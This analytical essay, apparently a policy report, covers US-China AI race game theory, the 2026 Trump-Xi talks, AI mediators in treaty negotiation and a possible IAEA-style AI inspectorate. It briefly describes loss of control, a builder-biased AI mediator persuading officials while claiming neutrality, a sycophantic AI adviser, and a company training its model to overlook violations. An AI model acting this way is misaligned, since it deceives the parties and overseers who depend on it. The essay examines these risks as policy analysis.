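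The 25% threshold comes from invented payoffs and depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe is assumed to be. If a catastrophe is valued at −900 instead of −100, the threshold falls to 5%. At the sceptics' 0.12% from the FRI study, a state would need to put the loss at more than 41,000, over 400 times the value of winning, before it would decide against racing alone. Governments can therefore agree about *p* and still choose differently because they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

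### "The Manhattan Trap"

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) contains the best-known argument that the superpowers already face an assurance problem, which it calls a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing disastrous, for three reasons.

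A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. A technology able to defeat every army would also be lethal to its makers if they lost control of it. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, which would leave little time to develop controls. Whoever controlled the system inside the United States could also overpower American democracy as easily as they could overpower a foreign state.

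The paper's payoff table gives each side 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing. A lone racer is meant to get 2 and its restrained rival 0. So a state should hold back even if it sees only an 11% chance that its rival will too. The game above gives the same threshold when a state puts the chance of catastrophe at 75%, so the table makes cooperation look easy.

Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. That isn't quite enough. In the game above, both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race at *any* risk above zero, but below 25% each would still rather race alone. For an assurance problem, racing alone has to be worse than mutual restraint. Their three dangers can add up to that. If war, loss of control and domestic takeover each had an independent 10% chance and were all equally bad, the chance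 of at least one would be

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%,

just above the threshold. A government that takes only one of them seriously would stay below it.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a government that races despite knowing the risk. In their example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would mean human extinction. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and considers that equally bad, so it races. Katzke and Futerman propose verification as the remedy. An inspection system that reduced the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, even if nobody changed their estimate of the risk of losing control.

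Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. This seems too optimistic. The companies closest to superintelligence in 2026 also sell AI commercially, and inspectors have trouble telling forbidden training from permitted work on the same chips. Katzke and Futerman also suggest keeping training clusters away from the computers that run military AI. This would reduce the military secrets inspectors could see, but it wouldn't help them identify the forbidden project.

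### Ozone, climate and nuclear tests

Past scientific assessments have had mixed results. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. By 1986 an international assessment had given diplomats a common account of the science. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

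So full scientific agreement wasn't necessary, but the incentives to cooperate were unusually good. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that, by the American government's estimates, cutting CFCs was worth it for the United States even if no other country joined. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In terms of the game, the assessment helped show the United States, the largest producer, that holding back was its best choice whatever others did.

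Climate change has been assessed more thoroughly and for longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was founded in 1988, and governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990. Each country pays the whole cost of its own emissions cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else, and a shared report doesn't change that. The assessments did help governments reach the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each country sets its own target.

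Nuclear testing is a closer parallel to AI because the parties were military rivals. In 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and agreed on a worldwide network of monitoring stations. American tests that autumn suggested that small explosions were harder to detect than the experts had thought. When the United States asked to reopen the question, the Soviet Union suspected a trick. Rivals can stop agreeing on an assessment of a young science when new data arrive, and AI research produces new data every week.

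The Group of Scientific Experts, which included seismologists from both blocs, began work in 1976. It designed a system for exchanging earthquake data and tested it in worldwide exercises in 1984 and 1991. Governments didn't begin negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests until 1994, after the Cold War had ended, and then finished the treaty in under three years. The earlier work probably saved time, because the negotiators inherited a system that scientists had already tested. But two decades of cooperation hadn't made the governments want a ban. The treaty has still not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

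### The assessments of 2026

AI now has two bodies of this kind. One, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published the second edition of its International AI Safety Report in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and some 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report reviews the evidence but doesn't recommend policies. It records wide disagreement among experts about loss of control, so a government can't take a value of *p* from it. Time magazine reported that the United States, which had supported the first edition, declined to back the second.

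The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The General Assembly approved its 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's mandate excludes military uses, which are central to any race for a decisive advantage.

Both bodies can still help smaller states and officials who need a neutral summary. But in the game, a shared assessment works only if each racer knows the other accepts it, and one of the two main racers has distanced itself from both bodies.

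### What Trump and Xi agreed

The direct talks between Washington and Beijing made more progress, but less than some headlines suggested. Neither government's account of the May 2026 meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing explicitly mentioned AI, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

The United States and China reached some agreement on AI at their September summit in Washington. CBS News reported that both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, but it appeared the day before the governments' announcements. Trump said the same weekend that the United States was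 "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up American AI to China because his country was at least a year ahead.

VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the incident channel was not yet operational in mid-November and that the two sides had relied on direct contact between senior officials. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for "artificial intelligence".) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would use the next talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

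Shared tests would come closest yet to Aumann's example. Each government could run the same test on its own models and report the results without handing over the models, though governments would still have to believe each other's reports.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account also recorded a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

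Reports of "minimum guardrails" come from Trump's own remarks. In Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both thought safety measures, at least minimal ones, would be good. Asked what that meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Back at the White House on 20 November, he said "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, confirms the announcement and adds that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. On the day he met Xi, Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

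Bessent claimed a more specific result, that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke of human control in general and mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. The report adds that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would cover much more than the 2024 agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in late November that neither side had explained how it would work.

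The two governments have agreed to talk and to set up an emergency channel. They have discussed shared tests and guardrails, and one government has reported an understanding about military AI. They haven't announced a limit on training, a common estimate of the danger or a method of verification. The emergency channel could still stop an accident from becoming a crisis, and it would give officials practice in sharing unwelcome information.

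Fearon's commitment problem also appears in these talks. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem while both of them were in charge. But Trump has about two years left in office, and the Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, one analyst said the election had made it harder for him to deliver whatever he promised. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad.

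Relations had become tenser by the start of December. On 30 November, Washington warned American companies that new Chinese regulations had made China a riskier place to do business, and Beijing accused Washington of double standards. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

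## Can AI help states negotiate limits on advanced AI?

Two governments that both want a limit on AI training still have to agree on where to set it, who may inspect what, and what each gets in return for concessions. AI could help them reach a deal by serving in four roles, which require very different amounts of trust.

A private adviser works for one government. It summarises the files, predicts what the other side wants and drafts arguments, and the other side need not know about it. A delegate also serves one government, but it makes and accepts offers itself, within limits that government has set. A neutral mediator hears both sides in confidence and proposes deals. A shared model is a calculation that both sides can run to see a proposal's effects, such as how many data centres a compute threshold would open to inspectors.

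Any government can start using an AI adviser immediately, but both governments in a negotiation must consent to an AI mediator, which will hold information that each is hiding from the other.

### Finding a trade

Forethought sketches a design in which each government briefs its own AI delegate, and the delegates talk to a neutral AI mediator. The mediator first has to find out what each side cares about, so it reads briefing papers and privately asks each side about trade-offs, such as whether it would admit twice as many inspectors in return for a threshold ten times higher. With enough answers, it can estimate how much weight each side puts on each issue.

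The mediator then searches for packages of terms. A draft treaty with 12 open questions and four possible answers to each has 4¹² (about 17 million) versions. A computer that scores a million versions a second can score them all in about 17 seconds, while diplomats might discuss a few dozen in a month. Finally, the mediator shows a draft of the best package to each side separately, collects objections and revises the text. A government can tell the mediator privately that it would accept a draft, and its rival learns this only if the rival accepts too.

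Much of the gain comes from trading one issue for another. Suppose that states A and B disagree about the compute threshold and the intrusiveness of inspections. A wants a low threshold and intrusive inspections, and B wants a high threshold and light ones. Each divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much it cares. A puts 70 on the threshold and 30 on inspections, and B puts 30 on the threshold and 70 on inspections. If they meet halfway on both, each scores

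0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50.

If A gets its threshold and B gets its inspections, each scores 70. They may not find this trade by themselves, because a state that admits it cares little about an issue can no longer demand much in return for conceding it.

### Why the parties might lie

The same fear applies to a mediator. Suppose the mediator looks for the best package that gives both sides equal scores under the weights they report. If both are honest, each gets 70. If A instead claims to care equally about the two issues, it still gets its threshold, but this appears to be worth only 50 to A. To equalize the scores, the mediator also gives A a sixth of what it wants on inspections. Both sides then score about 58 by the reported weights, but by its true weights A gets 70 + 30/6 = 75.

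If both sides claim to care equally about everything, the mediator sees nothing to trade. It may then split both issues, which leaves them with 50 each. The true scores, with A's first, are:

| | B is honest | B claims 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | 70, 70 | 58, 75 |
| **A claims 50/50** | 75, 58 | 50, 50 |

Each side does best by lying if its rival is honest and by being honest if its rival lies. This is a game of chicken, in which each side hopes to be the only liar and both may end up with the same result as without a mediator.

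The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even a perfect mediator can't fully solve this kind of problem. They considered the simplest bargain, in which one side may sell something to the other and only each side knows what the thing is worth to it. They assumed that the two values are independent and come from continuous, overlapping ranges, so that a worthwhile deal is possible but not certain. Then no procedure can satisfy all of these conditions:

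- Each side does best by telling the truth.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- A sale happens whenever the buyer values the thing more than the seller does.
- No outsider has to put in money.

The theorem applies to every procedure, whether or not AI runs it. If the parties could achieve an outcome by lying to one mediator, they could also achieve it by telling the truth to another mediator that distorts their answers in the same way.

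Suppose B would admit inspectors in return for access to foreign chips. The loss to B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and so is the benefit to A. Even the best possible procedure then produces a deal only when the benefit exceeds the loss by at least 25. It misses 44% of the deals worth making, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only 16% of the total gain.

So the theorem doesn't rule out useful mediation. Other states could subsidise the deal, and the difficulty disappears if everyone knows that A's benefit is larger than B's cost. The mediator could also check claims against a government's internal papers, but a government might prepare papers with that check in mind. Forethought accepts that misreporting will sometimes help a state, and aims for systems where it rarely does or where it is hard to tell when it would.

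### Leaks and hidden bias

If the parties do tell the truth, the mediator becomes an attractive target for spies. If A discovers that B would accept any deal worth at least 45 points, A can insist on its threshold and on 36% of what it wants on inspections, which gives A 81 points and B 45. A can also learn about B's priorities from the drafts, without any theft. If every draft that A sees has a low threshold, A can guess that B cares less about that issue. Forethought concedes that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today.

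Whoever builds the mediator could also bias it in their own favor. A package that gives A its threshold and a fifth of what it wants on inspections is worth 76 to A and 56 to B. B may accept it because 56 is better than the 50 it would get from splitting everything, and never learn that a fair mediator would have found a package worth 70 to B. A persuasive AI could defend the biased package to hundreds of officials, with different arguments for each, while claiming to mediate. A second mediator, built by the other state, could expose a crude bias, but like a second AI inspector, it would be one more system holding the states' secrets.

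Ordinary chatbots wouldn't be neutral mediators. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put tens of thousands of questions about deterrence and crises to eight language models. According to KIOS's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17% of scenarios, while Llama, Qwen2 and Gemini favoured escalation much more often, in up to 45%. The models also tended to give more aggressive advice to an imaginary American, British or French diplomat than to a Russian or Chinese one. The companies have since replaced these models, but anyone who proposes an AI mediator would have to run similar tests on it.

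### What experiments have found

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested AI as a mediator. 164 people each played an online seller, and an AI played a customer who complained of receiving the wrong basketball jersey. The two argued over a refund, the bad reviews they had posted about each other, and who should apologise. An AI mediator could step in after each message in 55 of the disputes, an untrained person could do so in 50, and the other 59 had no mediator.

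The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The sellers' negative emotion, which another AI rated from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. Human mediators produced no clear fall. Somebody walked away from 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 58% of those with a human mediator and 54% of those with none, but differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.53). Reliably detecting an 11-point gap would take about 340 disputes in each group.

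The AI also seemed better than people at finding joint gains when the two sides had different priorities, as A and B do, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

The most useful experiment on AI advisers and delegates is a trading game. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player privately knew what each colour was worth to them. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on moves the player had drafted, and a delegate made moves for the player. The same language model powered all three, and players could decline the help on any turn.

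In an earlier study, groups without AI had captured 53.7% of the largest possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, the coach by 2.6 and the adviser by 0.6. Only the delegate's effect was significant (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after a correction for the three comparisons (p = 0.10), although the paper's abstract describes it as significant. The groups with a delegate also did slightly better than a simulation in which AI made every move, even though players used the delegate for only about half of their proposals, so luck may explain part of the gain.

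The players preferred the adviser anyway. When asked which mode they would use again, 44% chose the adviser and 19% the delegate. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making it smaller than larger. Zhu and colleagues think these changes explain why the adviser helped so little. Ministers would want the same control because they have to answer for the result. Governments would therefore accept an adviser most readily, even though it had the weakest measured benefit.

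A state with a better delegate might also exploit its rival. That didn't happen in the chip game, where people who never used the delegate for a proposal scored 22% more than people in games without AI. But the people who chose to play for themselves may have been good bargainers already, and everyone had access to the same system. If one state's AI were a year ahead, the other might reasonably refuse to let machines bargain at all. Giving both sides the same tools would help, provided the weaker side could inspect them.

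An adviser can also make its user more stubborn. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared how well an AI and professional mediators prepared 38 students to negotiate with two imaginary roommates about chores, noise and guests. After an 8-to-10-minute conversation, students in both groups trusted their mediator more and felt more confident of a good outcome for everyone. The AI's guesses about the students' preferences had a typical error 36% lower than the professionals'.

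However, the AI expressed approval about twice as often as the professionals did. Students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important than before on a five-point scale, while those who talked to a person rated them 0.36 points less important. In a second test with 22 students, new instructions halved how often the AI expressed approval, but the students' trust in it no longer clearly rose. Nobody in either test went on to negotiate, so it is unknown whether the preparation leads to better deals. The AI also spoke to only one party, so it couldn't find trades that depended on what the others wanted.

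The Habermas Machine, an earlier system from 2024, searched for common ground within a group. As Bergen and Kraus describe it, a language model drafted statements on a social or political question, and the system ranked the drafts by predicting how much each member would like them. Forethought cites the system as evidence that quick AI facilitation is feasible. But a statement is easier to agree to than a treaty because it doesn't oblige anyone to give anything up.

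All of these tests differ greatly from treaty talks. The sellers could earn only an extra $3 for a good deal. They spoke for themselves, while a diplomat speaks for ministries, armed forces and a legislature that may disagree with one another and reject the result. Hale and Gratch gave the mediator each side's stated priorities and paid sellers according to those priorities, so they didn't test whether a government would mislead the mediator. A limit on AI training also has to last for years, whereas a chip trade is over once both players accept. The experiments give some reason to think that AI can spot trades when it knows what people want, but much less reason to think that rival states would tell it what they want.

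### What diplomats use now

Diplomats already use AI, mostly as a private adviser. According to *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, it drafts speeches, analyses videos of UN Security Council debates and sorts consular emails. Vaswani's *AI can't broker peace* recounts how Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built himself a searchable archive of speeches and transcripts.

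Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of President Putin, described a more partisan use in November 2026. He said one can ask an AI to draft a diplomatic agreement and then ask how the draft could better reflect Russia's position. *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*, a report by the Romanian outlet Gândul, adds that he didn't say whether he had done this in the talks on Ukraine. If both sides work this way, each will arrive with better-argued demands, which won't necessarily bring them closer to agreement.

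CSIS has built a program called Strategic Headwinds that tries to take account of both sides. It draws on 374 peace agreements and on news reports of Russia's and Ukraine's positions. The user enters priorities, and the program drafts a deal and estimates how acceptable each party would find its terms, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, relaying The Economist. Its designers meant it to support Western diplomats, so it is still an adviser. It also has to use public information to infer what each party would accept, and governments often exaggerate their demands in public.

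In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries used an AI facilitator in Bonn to compare their priorities before wider talks. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* reports that 91% of them found something they would otherwise have missed, and that coordination took 60% less time. The founders of the start-up that makes the tool wrote the article and mention no comparison group. The nine countries were also preparing together, which is easier than bargaining with a rival.

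The volume of documents may be the best reason to use AI in large negotiations. Gabriela Ramos, who worked on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, told a panel in February 2026 that the talks involved 193 countries and 55,000 comments, and that AI could have helped to map each country's position. Digital Watch's summary of the event, *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), reports that Charlie Posniak of the Belfer Center named deliberate misrepresentation as one of the main unsolved technical problems. None of these pilots places an AI between two rivals who both give it confidential information.

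### Models that both sides can run

Shared models have a longer record in real treaty-making, and using them doesn't require anyone to reveal secrets. In the 1970s, a UN conference on the law of the sea was negotiating what companies should pay to mine metal-rich lumps on the deep ocean floor, which belongs to no country. Developing countries wanted a large share of the proceeds, while states with mining companies wanted low charges. Nobody had run such a mine, so nobody knew what it would earn. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a computer model of one that let delegates see how much the company would keep under any mix of fees, royalties and profit shares.

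In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) examined four negotiations that used models, including this one. He found that a model that appears independent and credible can help negotiators find joint gains and give opponents a neutral way to test proposals. It can also help them save face, because a delegate who changes position after seeing a calculation does not appear to have given in to an opponent. But he warned that models may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values clash.

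A new American government refused to sign the finished convention in 1982, largely because of its mining rules, and a further agreement in 1994 set aside most of the detailed payment terms. The United States had still not joined when Groves (2012) argued, in *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*, that it should stay out. The model had helped delegates find terms, but it couldn't bind the next president to them. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and a cleverer mediator wouldn't remove it. At most, it could look for deals that never give either side a good opportunity to cheat, for example by lowering a compute threshold in steps as each side admits more inspectors.

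Seabed negotiators later had too many models. By 2019, they had African, Chinese and German models and a new one from MIT, according to DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019). The African model valued the cobalt almost 30% higher than the next highest estimate, while the Chinese model supported a royalty of no more than 2%. The MIT team compared all four for the International Seabed Authority (2022), but it could not access the German model and relied on a report and on answers from the German ministry. As of early 2026, no commercial mining contract had been approved, according to Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against deep-sea mining.

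European governments had more success with acid rain, which forms when sulphur and other pollutants from one country drift into another's clouds. In 1985 they agreed to cut sulphur emissions by a flat 30%. According to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*, they did this without an integrated model. They were preparing a flat cut of 60% when they changed the plan because of a model called RAINS. It showed how each country's emissions spread, where they fell, how much acid the soil there could absorb, and what each further cut would cost.

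In *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, Hordijk and Amann (2007) report that sample calculations showed targeted cuts would protect more forests and lakes for less money, though some countries would have to do more than others. In 1992 the negotiators asked for a range of scenarios. They chose one in which 7% of ecosystems would receive more sulphur than they could tolerate, down from 30% in 1990. With small changes, it became the basis of a treaty among 33 governments in 1994. Hordijk and Amann say the treaty saved several billion euros a year compared with equal cuts. Both led the work on RAINS, so they aren't neutral judges of its value, but the treaty itself shows the change from equal to targeted cuts.

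Governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain had reasons to trust the model. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, which built it, had staff from many countries and funding from scientific organisations in the East and the West. Each government could review its own data with the modellers, who put the information online.

A shared model of AI limits could begin with the trade between A and B, which has a flaw that the points don't reflect. A low threshold needs intrusive inspections, since a few hundred chips may be enough to break it. If A accepts light inspections in return for its low threshold, B may be able to break the rule unnoticed. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will comply, the threshold is worth 35 points to A instead of 70. A would have done better to split both issues for 50 points, as long as inspectors could check that compromise.

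Negotiators could use the model to learn this before anyone signed. For each threshold, it would estimate how many sites inspectors would have to visit, what the visits would cost and how large a violation might stay hidden. Some of the inputs, such as the speed and power draw of chips, are public or easy to measure. Others are much less certain than the chemistry of acid rain, especially how dangerous an AI model someone could train with a given amount of compute and how fast better algorithms will change that. Washington and Beijing would not have to agree to any limit before commissioning a model from an institute that neither controls. If each builds its own instead, they will probably argue about algorithms as the seabed negotiators argued about cobalt.

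## Can AI give international institutions the capacity they lack?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, somebody would have to keep a register of chips, read declarations and send inspectors. No international body can do this today. The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and companies together for two days a year, but it doesn't negotiate, and the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget, as Camelli and de Mooij note in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, is the best guide to what an AI agency would need and how long governments might take to build one.

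### How big would the agency be?

The agency would need engineers who can check that a data centre matches its declaration, and evaluators who can test a model for dangerous abilities. It would also need analysts to investigate incidents, lawyers to turn technical limits into rules, and translators.

Many countries would also need the agency's help. More than 150 have no AI computing hub, according to Camelli and de Mooij, and many can't test models for safety. Their governments can't check what companies on their territory declare, or judge whether the agency's accusations against another country are sound. Nuclear inspection raises the same problem, and the IAEA trained more than 350 experts from 147 states in the year to June 2025, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

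The IAEA's records also give a rough idea of the fieldwork. In 2023 its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, or about 4.7 days for each of their roughly 3,000 checks. If an AI inspectorate visited every site once a year and took as long as the IAEA does, its workload would depend on how widely the world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips are scattered:

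| Average chips per site | Sites | Inspector-days a year | Compared with the IAEA in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 | 930 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 9,300 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 93,000 | nearly 7 times |

With a limit near 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could skip most small sites. MIRI's draft covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so it could require an inspectorate several times the size of the IAEA's unless governments first moved the chips into fewer buildings.

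Governments could afford either. The EU complained that members still owed the IAEA €124.2 million for 2025, nearly a third of its regular budget, so the whole budget is somewhat more than €370 million. This budget pays for all the IAEA's work, including on nuclear power and medicine, and is about half the price of the chips for one 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

Skilled people are harder to find than money. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, call the pool of people qualified to work on the security risks of advanced models "shallow" and note that competition for them is fierce. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. An agency that wanted 200 evaluators as good as them would need the equivalent of 4% of that workforce, and would be recruiting on civil service salaries.

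National institutes could supply some of these evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. By the end of that year it had tested more than 30 models, for instance to see how much they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It relies on companies to share their models voluntarily, and its tests wouldn't reveal a training run that a company had kept secret.

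An international body would need fewer people if it certified whole countries, as Robert Trager and colleagues propose, on the model of the organisation that audits national air safety regulators. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, contrasts this with his own proposal for an International AI Agency that monitors individual companies and clusters, much as the IAEA monitors reactors. Certifying 50 regulators takes far less work than visiting 2,000 data centres. But a certificate gives little assurance if the government that runs the regulator is also behind the violation, which is what the US and Chinese governments fear most from each other.

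### Why the IAEA took so long

An AI that drafted treaty clauses overnight would have sped up the model agreement behind most of today's nuclear inspections by a few months at most. The IAEA opened in 1957, and its first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Governments didn't finish the model agreement until 1971, but the committee that negotiated it took less than a year. Most of the wait was for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections and came into force only in 1970.

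Plans for AI allow much less time. MIRI's draft gives governments 120 days to register their clusters, and Amodei hopes a slowdown will gain an extra year or two. Belfield describes a more gradual route. National institutes begin by testing new models and sharing their methods, and governments use the international AI summits to turn those methods into common standards. The agency then checks whether companies follow the standards, at first by reading what they publish and eventually by trying out inspections at data centres. He thinks building such institutions may take "years or decades". Governments have already fallen behind on the common standards. They had hoped to prepare proposals for shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit of February 2025, but the summit ended without any.

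Suppose, for illustration, that an agency takes five years to set up, one step after another: 24 months for ratification, 12 to agree on a budget and a director, 6 to draft detailed rules, 12 to recruit and train inspectors, and 6 to build the chip register. If AI halves the time for the last three steps, the total falls from 60 months to 48. Even if AI made those steps instant, governments would still need 36 months for the first two.

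Training is one step that AI could shorten but not remove. The IAEA's introductory course for inspectors lasts six months, and 11 people completed it in the year to June 2025. AI could teach the rules and set exercises at any hour and in any language. Shaw and colleagues suggest that digital twins, detailed computer models of particular sites, could help inspectors prepare better questions before a visit. But the IAEA held 34 of that year's 78 staff courses outside its headquarters, mostly at nuclear facilities that member states had opened for the purpose. Data-centre inspectors would need similar practice, so at least one company would have to give them access to its site.

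Ratification depends on the consent of governments, and many are slow to give it even when the text is ready. The IAEA's board approved a stronger set of inspection rights, the additional protocol, in 1997. By June 2025, 47 of the 191 states with inspection agreements had not brought it into force. In 2005 the board decided to replace a simplified agreement that largely exempts states with little nuclear material from inspection. A state can adopt the new text by exchanging letters with the IAEA, yet 13 still had the old one twenty years later.

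AI can't make members pay their share of the budget either, or find a director whom both the United States and China will accept. Even a fully staffed agency doesn't always get access. The IAEA stopped all its field checks in Iran in February 2026 because of the war there (IAEA, 2026). Governments may also be unwilling even to discuss AI in the forums they already have. Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty removed every mention of AI from the draft, and the conference still failed to agree on a final document.

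The best way around slow ratification is to start the technical work before a treaty is ratified. The nuclear test-ban treaty isn't in force, but governments set up a preparatory commission in 1996. The commission has built most of a worldwide monitoring network, which detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. The United States and China could likewise let a small joint office train inspectors and test a chip register before ratification. AI would probably save the most time in such an office, which would have few people to read and translate documents.

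### What AI already does for nuclear inspectors

The IAEA has used machine learning on real inspection work for several years. Its cameras photograph nuclear sites around the clock, and inspectors review the pictures for signs that somebody has moved nuclear material. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised image-recognition software for this review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. This is a small start, since the IAEA inspects more than 1,300 facilities. It reports a "substantial reduction" in the time inspectors spend on the pictures but gives no figure.

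Differences between sites are part of the difficulty. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that trains a separate model for each camera and area of interest, because no ready-made model recognises the relevant objects. The tool adds a small classifier to a general image model and trains the classifier to make one yes-or-no distinction, such as whether a transport container is in view. The software selects the pictures that would be most useful to label, an inspector labels them, and the software copies those labels to similar pictures. An AI agency might need less site-specific training, since racks of chips look much the same everywhere.

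The IAEA also collects news, scientific papers and social media posts in a database that updates twice a day. An AI ranks each item by its likely relevance, and analysts confirm or discard it, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day (Krawec, 2026). Krawec's paper, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. She considers a similar database about AI one of the easiest to create, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Software can also process hardware inventories, the closest thing to a chip register, but only governments can oblige companies to submit them. Krawec rates these inventories as much less feasible in the short term, because a central body would need the power to demand them.

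AI also gives inspectors new problems. It makes satellite pictures easier to fake, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Language models also hallucinate, producing plausible but false answers. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarizes a January 2025 workshop, says this was inevitable with the technology of the time. It recommends small models for well-defined tasks, and concludes that AI can't replace inspectors or recommend findings about a state. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but a government accused of cheating will still want to question a person who can explain the finding and take responsibility for it.

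There is less evidence that AI speeds up ordinary office work such as drafting and summarising. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's assistant Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months. By their own estimate, it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated Copilot separately and found no good evidence that the time saved made its staff more productive. An agency with forty staff and thousands of foreign-language declarations to read might gain more, because without AI it would leave many declarations unread.

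### Relying on the companies

An agency that rented its AI from OpenAI or Anthropic would depend on a company that it oversees. The company could raise the price or withdraw the model during a dispute. In the worst case, it could train the model to overlook the company's violations.

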